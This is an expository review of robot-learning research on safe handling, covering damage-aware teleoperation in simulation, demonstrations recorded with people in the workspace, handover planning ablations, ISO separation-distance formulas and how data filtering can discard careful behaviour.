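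A force limit is a sensible backup for any robot that works near fragile things, but tasks like the cabinet still need careful demonstrations. Brouwer and colleagues suggest comparing their policies with a system that combines a force-aware controller with a learned, vision-based planner. To separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the force limit, researchers could train one policy on ordinary demonstrations and another on demonstrations recorded with force warnings, then test each with and without a limit in the controller, counting broken objects as well as successful retrievals.

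## OopsieVerse: how operators treat fragile objects when damage is shown to them

The cabinet experiment can't show how gently people steer when nothing warns them, because its operator could watch the force readings and nobody recorded the same task without them. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in simulation. Its operators did the same household tasks with and without a live display of the damage they were causing. If ordinary teleoperation already produces careful demonstrations, the display should make little difference.

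A simulator is convenient for studying damage because it calculates every contact force, including the gripper's squeeze on an egg. OopsieVerse adds a damage calculation to the household simulators OmniGibson and RoboCasa and provides 32 tasks. Most have an easy solution that risks damage and a safer one that takes more care.

### The health score

The robot and every object start with a health of 100. Damage lowers this score permanently, and 0 means complete destruction. An object with several parts, such as a cabinet with drawers, has the health of its most damaged part.

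At each step of the simulation, the software takes the contact forces on a part and splits each force into two components. One points along the part's acceleration and is large in a knock or a fall. The other is at right angles to the acceleration and makes up most of the force in a squeeze or a steady push, when the object barely speeds up or slows down. The software adds up the sizes of these components to get $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$, then calculates

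$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E,\ 0)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the load on the part and $d$ is the health it loses in that step. The values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to knocks and to squeezing. $E$ is the load it can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it loses health above that load. Because the formula adds the sizes of the forces, two fingers pressing from opposite sides both add to the load.

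The paper's table of settings doesn't include an egg, so this example uses the wineglass's settings ($\beta$ = 0.5, $E$ = 15, $\Lambda$ = 100). If two fingers hold the egg still, each pressing with 16 newtons, $F_\perp$ is 32 and the load is 16. That is 1 above the limit, so the egg loses all 100 points in a single step. Under the same grip, a box of crackers ($\beta$ = 0.8, $E$ = 200) has a load of 25.6 and loses no points.

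With the software's default settings ($\beta$ of 1, $E$ of 30 and $\Lambda$ of 0.1), the egg could also withstand up to 15 newtons from each finger, but at 16 newtons it would lose only 0.2 points per step and last for 500 steps. In both cases, an operator who holds the egg with 2 newtons gets the same perfect score as one who holds it with 14, because health measures damage and a grip can be much firmer than necessary without causing any.

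Balaji and colleagues chose the settings by hand and describe the damage model as an approximation. Some values look rough. A beer bottle has the same settings as a wineglass, while a wine bottle can take more than three times the load. Changing these settings could cause a run that was classed as safe to be classed as unsafe. A comparison between two groups of operators is less sensitive to such changes because the same settings apply to both, but the size of the difference could still change.

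Temperature and liquid can also lower an object's health. A laptop can touch up to 20 simulated water particles without damage, but loses 5 health points per step for each particle above 20.

### Recording with and without the display

Operators in the study performed five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf that also held bottles and a wineglass, picking up an egg, adding a log to a lit fireplace, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping dirt off a countertop. In half of the episodes, they saw only the ordinary video. In the rest, they also saw a health bar for each object the software tracked. The bars revealed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind the furniture. The software could also tint damaged objects red.

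Operators probably couldn't feel contact in either case. The paper doesn't name the control device, but OopsieVerse's *Quickstart* describes steering with a keyboard or a SpaceMouse (a desktop controller), and neither pushes back when the robot touches something.

Operators without the display also couldn't see when an egg had broken. The health score doesn't alter the simulator's physics, so an egg with a health of 0 keeps its shape and the robot can still carry it away, whereas a real egg would have made a mess. This problem affects the egg task more than shelving or pouring, where operators could still see a bottle fall or water land on the laptop.

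The paper reports 90 demonstrations in its task description and 450 in its conclusion, but its task-by-task table adds up to 360, half of them with the display. The table lists 90 episodes each for shelving and the egg, and 60 each for the other three tasks. The 90 in the description was probably meant as the number per task, which would give 450 across the five tasks. The table is the most detailed of the three, so 360 is the best figure to use.

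More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many people recorded these episodes. All forty-five attempts at picking up an egg could have come from one person. If the same people recorded first without the display and then with it, practice alone could have made the later episodes safer.

It's also unclear what the operators were trying to do. The project's website, *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), describes the released recordings as "safe and unsafe" demonstrations, and its *OopsieBench* task list shows one video of each kind for most tasks. These labels may only record how the episodes turned out. But if the operators without the display were following instructions to demonstrate the risky shortcut, their episodes wouldn't represent ordinary teleoperation. The paper describes what each group could see but doesn't mention any instructions about care.

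### Five training sets

Balaji and colleagues state that the display led to significantly safer demonstrations, but they don't report how often the operators damaged anything. Their evidence comes from policies trained on the recordings. For each task, they trained the same kind of policy on five versions of the data:

| Training set | Episodes included |
|---|---|
| All data | Every episode |
| With display | Only episodes recorded with health feedback |
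| Without display | Only episodes recorded without it |
| Filtered episodes | Every episode except those in which any object's health fell below 95 |
| Filtered moments | Every episode, minus the time steps that came just before damage |

The policies received proprioception and images from three viewpoints, with each pixel labeled by object, but not forces or health scores. Policies trained on episodes with the damage display therefore had no more information at run time than the others, so any advantage had to come from how the operators moved.

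The software filters moments by removing any time step where the damage over the next eight steps exceeds a limit. Suppose an operator starts towards the crowded side of the shelf at step 60 and hits the wineglass at step 101. The filter removes roughly the last eight steps before the collision but keeps the earlier approach, although the mistake may have been the choice of side. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the method is short-sighted when it looks only a few steps ahead. Removing the whole episode also removes the approach, but it discards anything useful in the rest of the recording. Selecting by task success would instead keep this episode if the box ended up on the shelf.

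### Completion and safe completion

Each policy had 30 runs per task, with small random changes to the objects' positions and sizes. A run counted as a task completion if the robot reached the goal, even if it damaged objects along the way. It counted as a safe completion if every object's health also stayed above 95.

In all five tasks, policies trained on all the data, or only on episodes without the display, often finished the task but caused damage. Policies trained on episodes with the display, or on filtered data, completed the tasks safely much more often, with little drop in overall completion.

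The paper presents most of these results as a bar chart, and its text gives exact rates for only two of the tasks. When wiping the countertop, the policy trained on all data finished every time but did so safely in only 35% of runs. On the shelf, the policy trained without the display completed the task safely in 13% of runs. (Thirty-five per cent of 30 runs is ten and a half, so either the figure is rounded or the number of runs was different.)

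The countertop result is about force rather than fragile objects, because in that task the software tracks damage only to the robot. The robot starts to lose health when the load on one of its parts passes 70 newtons. An evaluation that checked only whether the counter was clean would have given this policy a perfect score, even though it overloaded its arm in about two thirds of the runs.

The comparison between episodes with and without the display is the most informative about the operators. Both training sets had the same number of episodes for each task, and the policies had the same design, so the policies should have caused similar damage if the operators had moved the same way in both conditions. The display therefore probably changed how people steered. The success of the filters also suggests that the full dataset contained a fair number of damaging episodes, since removing them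 would otherwise have changed little.

The display could have helped in at least two ways. It may have given operators information they lacked, such as how hard the gripper could squeeze before the egg lost health, or it may have reminded them that damage counted when they would otherwise have concentrated on finishing. If they lacked information, operators need better feedback from the robot, but if they weren't paying attention to damage, a sentence in the collection protocol might be enough. A third group, told to avoid damage but given no health bars, would help to distinguish these explanations.

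### Learning where to go

In the cabinet experiment, a policy without force readings used excessive force even though it had learned from gentle demonstrations. OopsieVerse's policies had no force readings either, yet better demonstrations made them safer. The shelf task suggests why. The policy trained on filtered episodes usually moved the cereal box towards the right side of the shelf, where there was a paper bag to push against but nothing fragile. The policy trained without the display kept pushing towards the fragile items.

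The labelled images show where the bag and the wineglass are, so a policy can learn to take the safer route without measuring any force. At the cabinet there was almost no safer route, so the robot needed to know how hard it was pushing. Demonstrations recorded with a damage display may therefore teach a robot which objects to avoid better than they teach it how firmly to hold one.

In a smaller experiment, Balaji and colleagues trained a simple policy to move a glass of water near electronics, using 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. The policy completed the task in every run, but only 20% of runs were safe. This type of policy predicts a single average action with some random variation around it, so it may have blended the safe and unsafe routes, as the policy in the carton example blended two grips.

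They then continued training that policy by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and receives a reward for good results. The reward was

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the task, the three $d$ terms are the damage from force, temperature and liquid, and $w$ sets how much the damage counts. Safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. The same approach raised safe shelving from 13% to 33%.

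In another task, a robot had to learn without demonstrations how to put down a plate. When the reward covered only the task, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get it closer to the target. Adding a damage penalty raised the share of runs completed safely from almost none to over 80%. Such a penalty is another way to teach careful behaviour where a simulator can measure the damage, though on a real robot each failed attempt might break a plate.

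### Forty trials on a real robot

Balaji and colleagues also tested two of the tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water, on a real Franka Panda, the same model of arm that DROID uses. For each task, they transferred two policies from the simulator without further training, one trained on episodes without the display and the other on filtered episodes. Each policy had ten trials, so the percentages below are out of 20 trials for each method.

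| Result | Without display | Filtered episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour, which included knocking over fragile objects and spilling water on the laptop, occurred in 15 of 20 trials with the first method and three of 20 with the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate fell by 60 percentage points, which is a reduction of four fifths, not the 60% the paper reports. Completion rates barely differed between the two methods.

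The hand-set damage thresholds matter less here because the researchers judged safety by watching for spills, breakage and unsafe contact, though they still used the thresholds to choose the training episodes. The paper doesn't mention whether the people scoring the trials knew which policy was running. Knowing this could have affected how they scored borderline cases.

According to the paper, the less careful policy learned only from episodes recorded without the display, but Balaji and colleagues write on the website that it learned from all the data. The trials measure the effect of filtering if the website is right, but the combined effect of filtering and the display if the paper is right, because many of the episodes that passed the filter probably came from operators who could see the health bars.

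These trials provide little evidence about grip because the policies could only open or close the gripper fully. The policies also received the objects' positions directly instead of camera images. The improvement came from the arm's path. Balaji and colleagues report on the website that the policy trained on filtered episodes poured farther from the laptop and made room on the shelf by pushing the box of crackers instead of the glass bottles.

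### GR00T: finishing a task and damaging the kitchen

Balaji and colleagues also found a gap between completion and safe completion when they tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on eight tasks without additional training. In this test, a safe completion meant finishing without any damage, which is stricter than keeping every object's health above 95. The first four tasks in the table ran in OmniGibson and the others in RoboCasa.

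| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attaching a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.3 |
| Opening a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Picking up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85.0 |
| Igniting wood | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Opening a single door | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Turning on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.5 |
| Moving an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |
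| Turning on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, GR00T completed the task in 60% of runs and did so safely in 11%. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every per-task percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs better. The health figure for the stove is probably on the wrong scale. If 8% of the runs caused no damage, those runs alone would bring the average health to at least 8, so the correct figure may be about 22.

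In the task of moving an item to the microwave, every successful run was safe, so the first two columns match. The low average health comes from the 80% of runs that failed. Measuring damage only in successful runs would have missed this, so failed runs need checking too.

A lack of task-specific training could explain some of the damage. A microwave door can swing only around its hinge, and a robot that pulls in a slightly different direction may strain it badly even as the door opens. More demonstrations in the simulator might have taught GR00T the right path. The researchers also tested π0 without further training on the four RoboCasa tasks. It completed 17.5% of its runs, none of them safely, but with so few completed runs it had little chance to record a safe one.

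GR00T's results don't show how carefully its demonstrators worked. A policy may damage a door because its demonstrators were rough, because it copied careful demonstrators imprecisely, or because the simulated door was unlike any in its training data. The experiment with the health display is better evidence about operators because it changed how they recorded the data and kept the policy design the same.

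### From simulated kitchens to DROID and ALOHA

OopsieVerse gives some reason to suspect that large real datasets contain careless handling that their success labels don't show. Its simulator operators, like DROID's and ALOHA's operators, probably couldn't feel how hard the gripper was squeezing. When they weren't shown the damage they caused, their demonstrations produced policies that finished tasks but damaged things. Showing them the damage helped.

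But the study could overestimate how often operators of real robots cause damage. Its operators worked in simulation and had less reason to be careful, since they didn't have to replace anything they broke or explain the damage to an owner. Operators in the same room as a real robot can also hear a knock or see a cup buckle, even if the cameras miss it. And Balaji and colleagues chose tasks with tempting but unsafe shortcuts, which would make damage more common than in a typical session of moving sponges and plastic toys.

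The study could also miss rough handling. An operator who squeezes every egg with 14 newtons might never break one in the simulator, so the habit would look safe. DROID and ALOHA could contain many such grips but few broken objects. Health scores can't show how common these grips are, even in simulation, but the contact forces the software uses to calculate health could.

The software described in OopsieVerse's guide can replay a demonstration and calculate each object's health. Researchers could easily use it on the existing recordings to report how often operators caused damage with and without the display, and how hard they squeezed the egg when they didn't break it. They could also repeat the experiment on a real DROID or ALOHA robot, putting force sensors inside an artificial egg and showing the readings to only half of the operators. If the operators without the readings squeezed much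 harder, that would be good evidence that ordinary recordings made on the same equipment contain unnecessarily firm grips.

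## HABIT: robot demonstrations with a person in the workspace

OopsieVerse's health scores cover household objects and the robot, but not people. In HABIT, a person is in the robot's workspace in all 10,563 episodes, which cover 60 tasks and total 164 hours. Song and colleagues recorded it because, they argue, existing datasets usually have no people in them and so can't show a robot yielding to anyone.

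### How human-absent are the other datasets?

The claim is mostly right for robot arms. Song and colleagues list DROID, Open X-Embodiment and RH20T among the datasets that treat the robot as the only active agent in the workspace, and DROID's protocol does try to keep operators out of view. In *Humanoid Everyday*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint that the few humanoid robot datasets often lack interaction between a person and the robot. Both groups were introducing their own datasets, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

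Some other robot datasets do include people. RH20T has some episodes in which a person cooperates with the robot or gets in its way, so calling it human-absent is too broad. Mobile ALOHA's robot stops for a high five. Song and colleagues discuss two more datasets, but in one the person steers an assistive robot for their own purposes, and in the other the robot follows a script while the person reacts to it. Neither dataset shows a robot responding to someone who is acting independently.

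Even handover research can lack recordings of a person and a robot together. *MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses real recordings for testing, but they contain only the motion of the person's hand and the object, and the robot exists only in simulation. According to the paper, training with real people is risky and expensive, which probably also explains much of the shortage of such demonstrations in other datasets.

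The clearest exceptions come from robots that drive or walk among people. In *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022), Karnan and colleagues recorded 8.7 hours of people teleoperating a wheeled robot and a four-legged one around a university campus by joystick to demonstrate considerate movement. The robots carried laser scanners, so researchers can compare a robot's speed with its distance from pedestrians. *NavWareSet* (2026) also includes inconsiderate driving. According to documentation from Voxel51, which provides a version of the dataset, the considerate and inconsiderate runs have matched starting conditions.

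Like SACSoN, these are navigation datasets, so HABIT still fills a real gap in the data for robot arms.

### Sixty tasks and three roles

HABIT's robot has two Franka arms with two-fingered grippers. An operator steers them with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, using software based on DROID's. A second person stands across a shared table from the robot. Three cameras on the robot's side record the scene ten times a second, and two more cover the person's side, including one worn on the person's head.

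The tasks fall into three groups of 20, according to the person's role:

- A *collaborator* does a job jointly with the robot. In one task, the robot lifts a cup and bowl off a tray and holds them in the air while the person lays a napkin underneath.
- A *coworker* works alongside the robot in the same space. In one task, the robot sorts cans while the person sorts glass and plastic bottles from the same table.
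- A *supervisor* directs the robot, for example by pointing to the container where the bread should go.

Early in the project, pairs of people given a plain instruction such as "clean the shelf with a duster together" divided the work in different ways. Song and colleagues therefore wrote a workflow for each task, which specifies who does each part and which parts must be finished before others can start. The workflows make the demonstrations more consistent, but they also let both people know what comes next.

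### Rules for the two operators

A robot operator who knows the workflow might act from memory and start moving towards a container before the person has pointed to it. The images would then give a policy no cue for the movement. Song and colleagues therefore required the operator and the person each to act only after seeing what the other had done, and banned any signal between them that the dataset doesn't record.

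HABIT also varied how long the supervisor waited before pointing, from zero to 30 seconds. In an early version of the data, the person pointed as soon as the instruction came, and the trained policy began to move before any gesture appeared. When trained on varied waits, the policy stayed still until the gesture came, even after delays of up to four minutes, far longer than any in training. It seems to have learned to wait for the gesture rather than for a certain length of time.

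HABIT's main rule for coworker tasks is that the operator must pull the arms back decisively, instead of finishing the movement, whenever the robot is about to hit the person or something the person is holding. The researchers wrote this rule down and told operators to follow it. None of the other large datasets described so far seems to have a written safety convention for people.

In an early version of the waste-sorting task, operators paused when the person approached, and the policy trained on those recordings often collided with people. The researchers therefore told operators to retreat instead, and the policy then learned to avoid the person.

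The paper doesn't explain why pausing worked so badly. Part of the answer may be that a stationary arm is still in the way of someone who keeps reaching. Imprecise copying could matter too. Suppose a policy can't tell whether the operator would yield or carry on, and blends the two equally. If carrying on means moving 1 centimetre forward and yielding means staying still, the robot moves half a centimetre towards the person. If yielding means moving 1 centimetre back, the blend is no movement at all. (π0.5, one of the policies in the HABIT tests, can choose between possible actions instead of averaging them, so this is probably not the whole explanation.)

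The early recordings included a person, and the operators tried to be considerate, but the policy still hit people. Song and colleagues conclude that human presence isn't enough and that operators have to demonstrate considerate behaviour consistently.

### Retreating is different from slowing down

HABIT requires the robot to retreat from a person's hand but has no rule about slowing down as the person gets closer. A robot can approach a hand at full speed and still retreat at the last moment. Slowing down would give it more time to stop and make any collision less forceful. The person's speed varies on purpose between episodes to teach the robot to match its timing to a partner, but this doesn't limit how fast the robot may move near a person.

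The paper does not report the robot's speed or its distance from the person. Its closest measure to these is whether the robot visibly retreats when the person's arm enters its workspace, so a robot that turns back 2 centimetres from a hand scores the same as one that turns back at 30 centimetres.

The length of the recordings offers a clue about speed. For their experiments, Song and colleagues also recorded the coworker tasks with the same operator and no second person. From their totals of hours and episodes, the average lengths are:

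| Task | Nobody else present | Person present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waste Sorting | 28.2 seconds | 31.4 seconds |
| Box Packaging | 45.2 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

The robot has about two occasions to yield in each waste-sorting trial and three in each box-packaging trial, so the extra time is 1 to 2 seconds per occasion. Retreating and coming back could easily take that long, so little of the extra time is likely to come from general slowness around the person. Operators could still have slowed briefly during each approach, which an average can't rule out.

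Researchers could check this with HABIT, which Song and colleagues have released publicly. They could calculate each gripper's speed from its recorded positions and estimate the person's position from the camera images. If the matched recordings are also available, they would allow an unusually well-controlled comparison of the same operator doing the same task with and without a person in the workspace.

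### Six tasks, with and without human-present data

Song and colleagues tested whether the data changes how a policy behaves. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a later version of NVIDIA's model, separately for each of six tasks. For four of the tasks, they also trained a version on robot-only recordings of the same task. The two collaborator tasks have no robot-only version because the robot can't do its part without a partner. Each training set had around 200 episodes.

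Each combination of task, policy and training data had 20 trials with a person present. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the workflow, and touched neither the person nor anything in the person's hands. This is a stricter test than in any of the DROID or ALOHA experiments. The results for π0.5 were:

| Task | Person's role | Success with HABIT | Compared with robot-only data |
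|---|---|---:|---|
| Table Serving | Collaborator | 95% | No comparison possible |
| Shelf Cleaning | Collaborator | 45% | No comparison possible |
| Waste Sorting | Coworker | 65% | Much higher |
| Box Packaging | Coworker | 85% | Much higher |
| Donut Serving | Supervisor | 95% | About the same |
| Food Storage | Supervisor | 70% | Higher |

The paper gives the exact robot-only rates only in charts, but its text describes the same pattern for both models, with the largest gains in the two coworker tasks. Collisions were the main problem in those tasks, and training on HABIT reduced them sharply. It made little difference in Donut Serving because the written instruction names the right donut, so the robot doesn't need to understand the gesture.

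The researchers also used the videos to count how often the robot retreated when the person's arm entered its workspace while it was acting. The π0.5 policies retreated all 92 times, 43 in Waste Sorting and 49 in Box Packaging. The GR00T policies retreated in 89% of 47 cases and 95% of 63, which works out to about eight collisions in total. Since the count for each trial stopped at its first failure, these would have occurred in eight different trials out of 40. There is no matching count for the robot-only policies.

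π0.5 failed seven of 20 Waste Sorting trials but retreated on every occasion the researchers counted, so by this measure its failures had little to do with yielding.

The same person played the human part in all of these trials and followed a set order of movements, so the comparison is fair in that every policy faced nearly the same reaches. But that person also appeared in HABIT's training data, and the paper doesn't mention whether they knew which policy was running. Someone who expects a collision may reach more hesitantly than someone who trusts the robot.

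In further tests with π0.5, average success across the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 64.2% when two people who weren't in the training data took over, and to 65.0% with unfamiliar clothing colours. For both models, most of the decline came from mishandled objects, and the robot still yielded well. In another test, two people stood side by side at the waste-sorting table, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurs in HABIT.

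### What the robot-only comparison leaves open

The robot-only policies had never seen another person in the workspace during their task training. A hand in the picture was therefore unfamiliar, which could have disrupted their behavior in ways unrelated to whether they had learned to avoid people. The HABIT policies had seen people and had seen operators retreat from them. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison shows that this combination works, but not how much each part contributes.

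A third training set with a person present but no rule about retreating would help. The early recordings in which operators paused come close to this, and the collisions that followed suggest the rule matters a lot. But the paper gives no numbers for that version.

Another experiment has a similar gap. The researchers first trained π0.5 on up to 100 episodes from each of 41 HABIT tasks, then fine-tuned it on one of two HABIT tasks it had not seen. In Waste Sorting, this policy needed 50 task-specific demonstrations to match one trained on 200 without the extra training. In Shelf Cleaning, it reached 60% success with 100 demonstrations, while the policy without the extra training never passed 45%, even with 200. But all the extra episodes came from the same pair of arms in the same room, and much of the improvement was in handling objects, so training on as much robot-only data might have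 produced some of the same gain.

Training on both robot-only and HABIT recordings seems to work better than training on either alone. On the two tasks where the researchers tried it, the policy trained on both did best whether or not a person was there. The food-storage policy trained only on HABIT couldn't do the task without a person there, because it kept waiting for somebody to point. Datasets need ordinary episodes as well as careful ones, because otherwise a policy may learn to behave as if a person were always present.

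### MobileH2R: the same people, with less careful demonstrations

Wang and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that HABIT lacks, although in simulation and without human operators. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, has to take an object from a person's hand. A planning program generates the demonstrations, and a policy learns from them by imitation. Every training scene contains a simulated person, so the researchers could make the demonstrations less careful without removing the person.

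The planner has two safety features. It runs inside the simulator, which gives it the person's positions over the next 1.5 seconds, so it can steer the robot around where the person will be. It also has to finish with the robot's base in front of the person, about 0.5 to 0.8 metres away, so the robot never reaches around somebody from behind.

The researchers removed one feature at a time, trained a new policy on the resulting demonstrations, and counted how often the robot touched the person. The first two sets of test scenes contain 1,000 scenes each, with simple and complicated human movements. The third has 144 and uses recorded hand movements.

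| Demonstrations | Simple | Complicated | Recorded | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both safety features | 6.6% | 20.5% | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Without looking ahead | 9.0% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| Without finishing in front | 13.7% | 31.0% | 14.6% | 19.8% |

The paper's text gives the second average as 16.1%, but the three results in its table average 15.5%. Either way, contact rose in all three sets, and the rise from 205 to 269 contacts in the 1,000 complicated scenes is too large to attribute to chance.

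A robot can avoid touching people by never going near them, but it may then run out of time. This doesn't explain the benefit of looking ahead, because the share of runs that timed out hardly changed. It may explain some of the benefit of finishing in front. In the simple scenes, 16.1% of runs timed out with both features, compared with 7.0% without finishing in front. Even so, the policy with both features succeeded more often in all three sets.

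The policy receives three-dimensional images of the person and the object and information about how they have just moved, but not how they will move next. It evidently learned some of the planner's foresight anyway, presumably because people's movements over the next second are fairly predictable. So a demonstrator with better information than the learner can still produce a useful demonstration, as long as the recording contains something that predicts what the demonstrator knew.

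MobileH2R therefore supports the idea that careful demonstrations make a policy safer around people, whether or not the data includes people. It doesn't show that human operators would demonstrate this carefully without being asked. The most careful version still touched the person in about one in nine runs, which would be unacceptable for a strong, fast-moving robot.

### How far away is far enough?

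Industry already has rules for slowing robots near people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets safety requirements for industrial robots in ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition took in most of an earlier specification on shared workspaces, ISO/TS 15066 (2016). One of the permitted methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot has to be able to stop before anyone reaches it. For constant speeds, the specification's formula for the smallest allowed separation is

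$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the sensor's field before being detected, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, its designers have to assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

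Suppose a robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. Let $C$ be 0.2 metres and $Z$ be 0.1 metres. The person could cover 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.05 metres while reacting and 0.075 metres while braking. Adding these distances to $C$ and $Z$ gives a minimum separation of 1.07 metres.

A slower robot also stops sooner, which shortens the distance that the person can cover in the meantime. With the same brakes, the formula gives:

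| Robot's speed | Smallest separation |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.07 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.81 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.57 m |

Read from right to left, the table shows how a robot should slow down as a person approaches. Researchers could also use it to check recordings, by plotting the robot's speed against its distance from the person in HABIT's coworker episodes and seeing how often operators stayed within the limit. Most episodes would probably exceed the limit, because two people reaching for items on the same table are often within half a metre of each other's hands.

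That would show that HABIT teaches a different convention from the one in industrial standards, but it wouldn't mean the operators were reckless. Handing over a duster requires a separation of zero, and ISO's rules allow close work by a different method, which limits the force and pressure of any contact instead of preventing it. The operators also always had an emergency-stop button available.

Reaction time would be a problem for a learned policy that had to meet the formula by itself. In the HABIT tests, the policies carried out four steps before using new images. If the steps ran at the cameras' rate of 10 hertz, a hand could go undetected for 0.4 seconds, plus the time needed to compute a response. Using 0.4 seconds for $T_r$ in the example raises the minimum separation from 1.07 to 1.70 metres, which is more than the width of many kitchen tables.

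### Should a certified controller do this instead?

Given these numbers, it is reasonable to argue that slowing near people shouldn't depend on training data. A separate controller with its own sensors can measure the distance, calculate the permitted speed and override the policy. Engineers can test that controller on its own and have it certified, and it would work the same way however the policy behaves around people.

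The strongest reason for this is reliability. Ninety-two retreats out of 92 is an excellent result for a learned policy, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% per encounter. At that rate, a robot that encountered 100 reaching hands a day could hit about three of them. Industrial safety functions, by contrast, must commonly have less than one dangerous fault per million hours of operation. That figure covers equipment faults and not, for example, a separation distance that somebody set too short, so the two are not directly comparable. The gap is still enormous, and no realistic number of demonstrations or test trials would close it.

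So the hard limit belongs in a controller, at least where suitable sensors exist, as is common in factories. In a home, a scanner that detects legs near the floor would miss a hand coming over the edge of a table, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots.

But like a force limit in the crowded cabinet, this controller can slow or stop the robot but can't find another way to do the task. If the arm has stopped above the bin the person wants to use, it stays there until the person moves away, and at a shared table that could happen every few seconds. The retreat in HABIT gets the arm out of the way. A policy can also learn to take the cans on the far side first, or to hold the bowl up until the napkin is flat. The most sensible approach is to use data like HABIT's to make these conflicts rarer and keep the controller for the ones that remain.

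A policy trained only on full-speed demonstrations may behave strangely when a controller slows the arm to a fifth of that speed, because each command moves the arm much less than it did in training. Recording some demonstrations with the controller switched on would prepare the policy for this. But those recordings would include slowdowns near people that the operator didn't choose, so anyone looking for evidence of careful operators would need to know when the controller had slowed the arm.

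## How filtering decides which episodes and moments are kept

An operator who pulls the robot's arm back from a colleague's hand has recorded a useful example, but a policy may never learn from it. The operator may discard the take, a reviewer may reject the episode, a script may cut the seconds in which the arm stood still, and the training method may leave out some of what remains. People design these filters to remove broken recordings, failed attempts and wasted time, but they seldom check whether the filters also remove careful behaviour.

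### Takes that the operator throws away

Operators can delete a fumbled attempt before anyone else sees it. If the software overwrites the attempt, the dataset won't even show that it happened. In the cabinet experiment, for example, the operator had to repeat any attempt that went over the force limits. The 100 remaining demonstrations would look the same whether the operator needed 105 tries or 300. That rule rewarded care. A simpler rule keeps any attempt that completes the task, however roughly. (DROID and RH20T kept their failures too.)

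How a project measures its operators' output could also affect how they handle objects. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by AgiBot's Maniformer team, describes six operators who improved over five to seven weeks from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030, or roughly four seconds per item. Experienced operators move several parts of the robot at once, and they may well be gentler too. But an operator measured by successful items per hour gets no credit for taking an extra second to set down a glass.

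The same team recommends accepting demonstrations based on how direct the path is, how continuous the motion is and how long the task takes, rather than on success alone. Policies trained on demonstrations with unnecessary detours reproduced about 90% of the extra path length, and when 80% of the data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. But an arm also takes a longer path when it goes around a wine glass, and it interrupts its motion when it waits for somebody. The team makes an exception for purposeful movements that gather information, and keeping clear of a glass would need a similar exception.

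### Scale's reviewers and the human hand

Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *From Video Review to Measurement*, describe how Scale, a company that supplies training data, checks robot demonstrations. In one sample of 4,088 labelled demonstrations, 292 failed the check, or 7.1%. They give these examples of reasons for rejecting a recording:

- The camera picture turns green.
- A camera is missing.
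- The task stops early.
- An object falls out of reach.
- Two actions overlap.
- The recording contains private information.
- A human hand enters the scene.

They don't report how many of the 292 failed for each reason, so the number of rejected hands is unknown.

Rejecting episodes that show a person's hands makes sense if the aim is to teach a robot to work alone. If somebody nudges a cup into the gripper, a policy may learn a grasp that works only with help. But the same rule could also reject an episode in which a colleague reaches across the table and the operator waits, and it could reject every episode in HABIT. If a company delivers only the recordings that pass, its customers can't tell whether people never came near the robot or reviewers removed the recordings in which they did.

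Another check is for mistakes that make the task impossible to continue, such as dropping, breaking or losing an object. This favours care to some extent, because it can catch a smashed glass, but it probably wouldn't catch a hard squeeze that left no visible damage. The check's name includes the word "unrecoverable", which suggests that an operator who drops something and picks it up again may pass.

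In a separate collection of first-person videos, recorded by people wearing cameras, Scale lists "pace too slow" as a reason for rejection. Given one video rejected as slow and one acceptable video, length alone is enough to tell which is which about 96% of the time. Someone carefully carrying a full glass could therefore look like someone wasting time. Choghari and colleagues don't list slowness among the reasons for rejecting robot demonstrations, but a company could easily add it.

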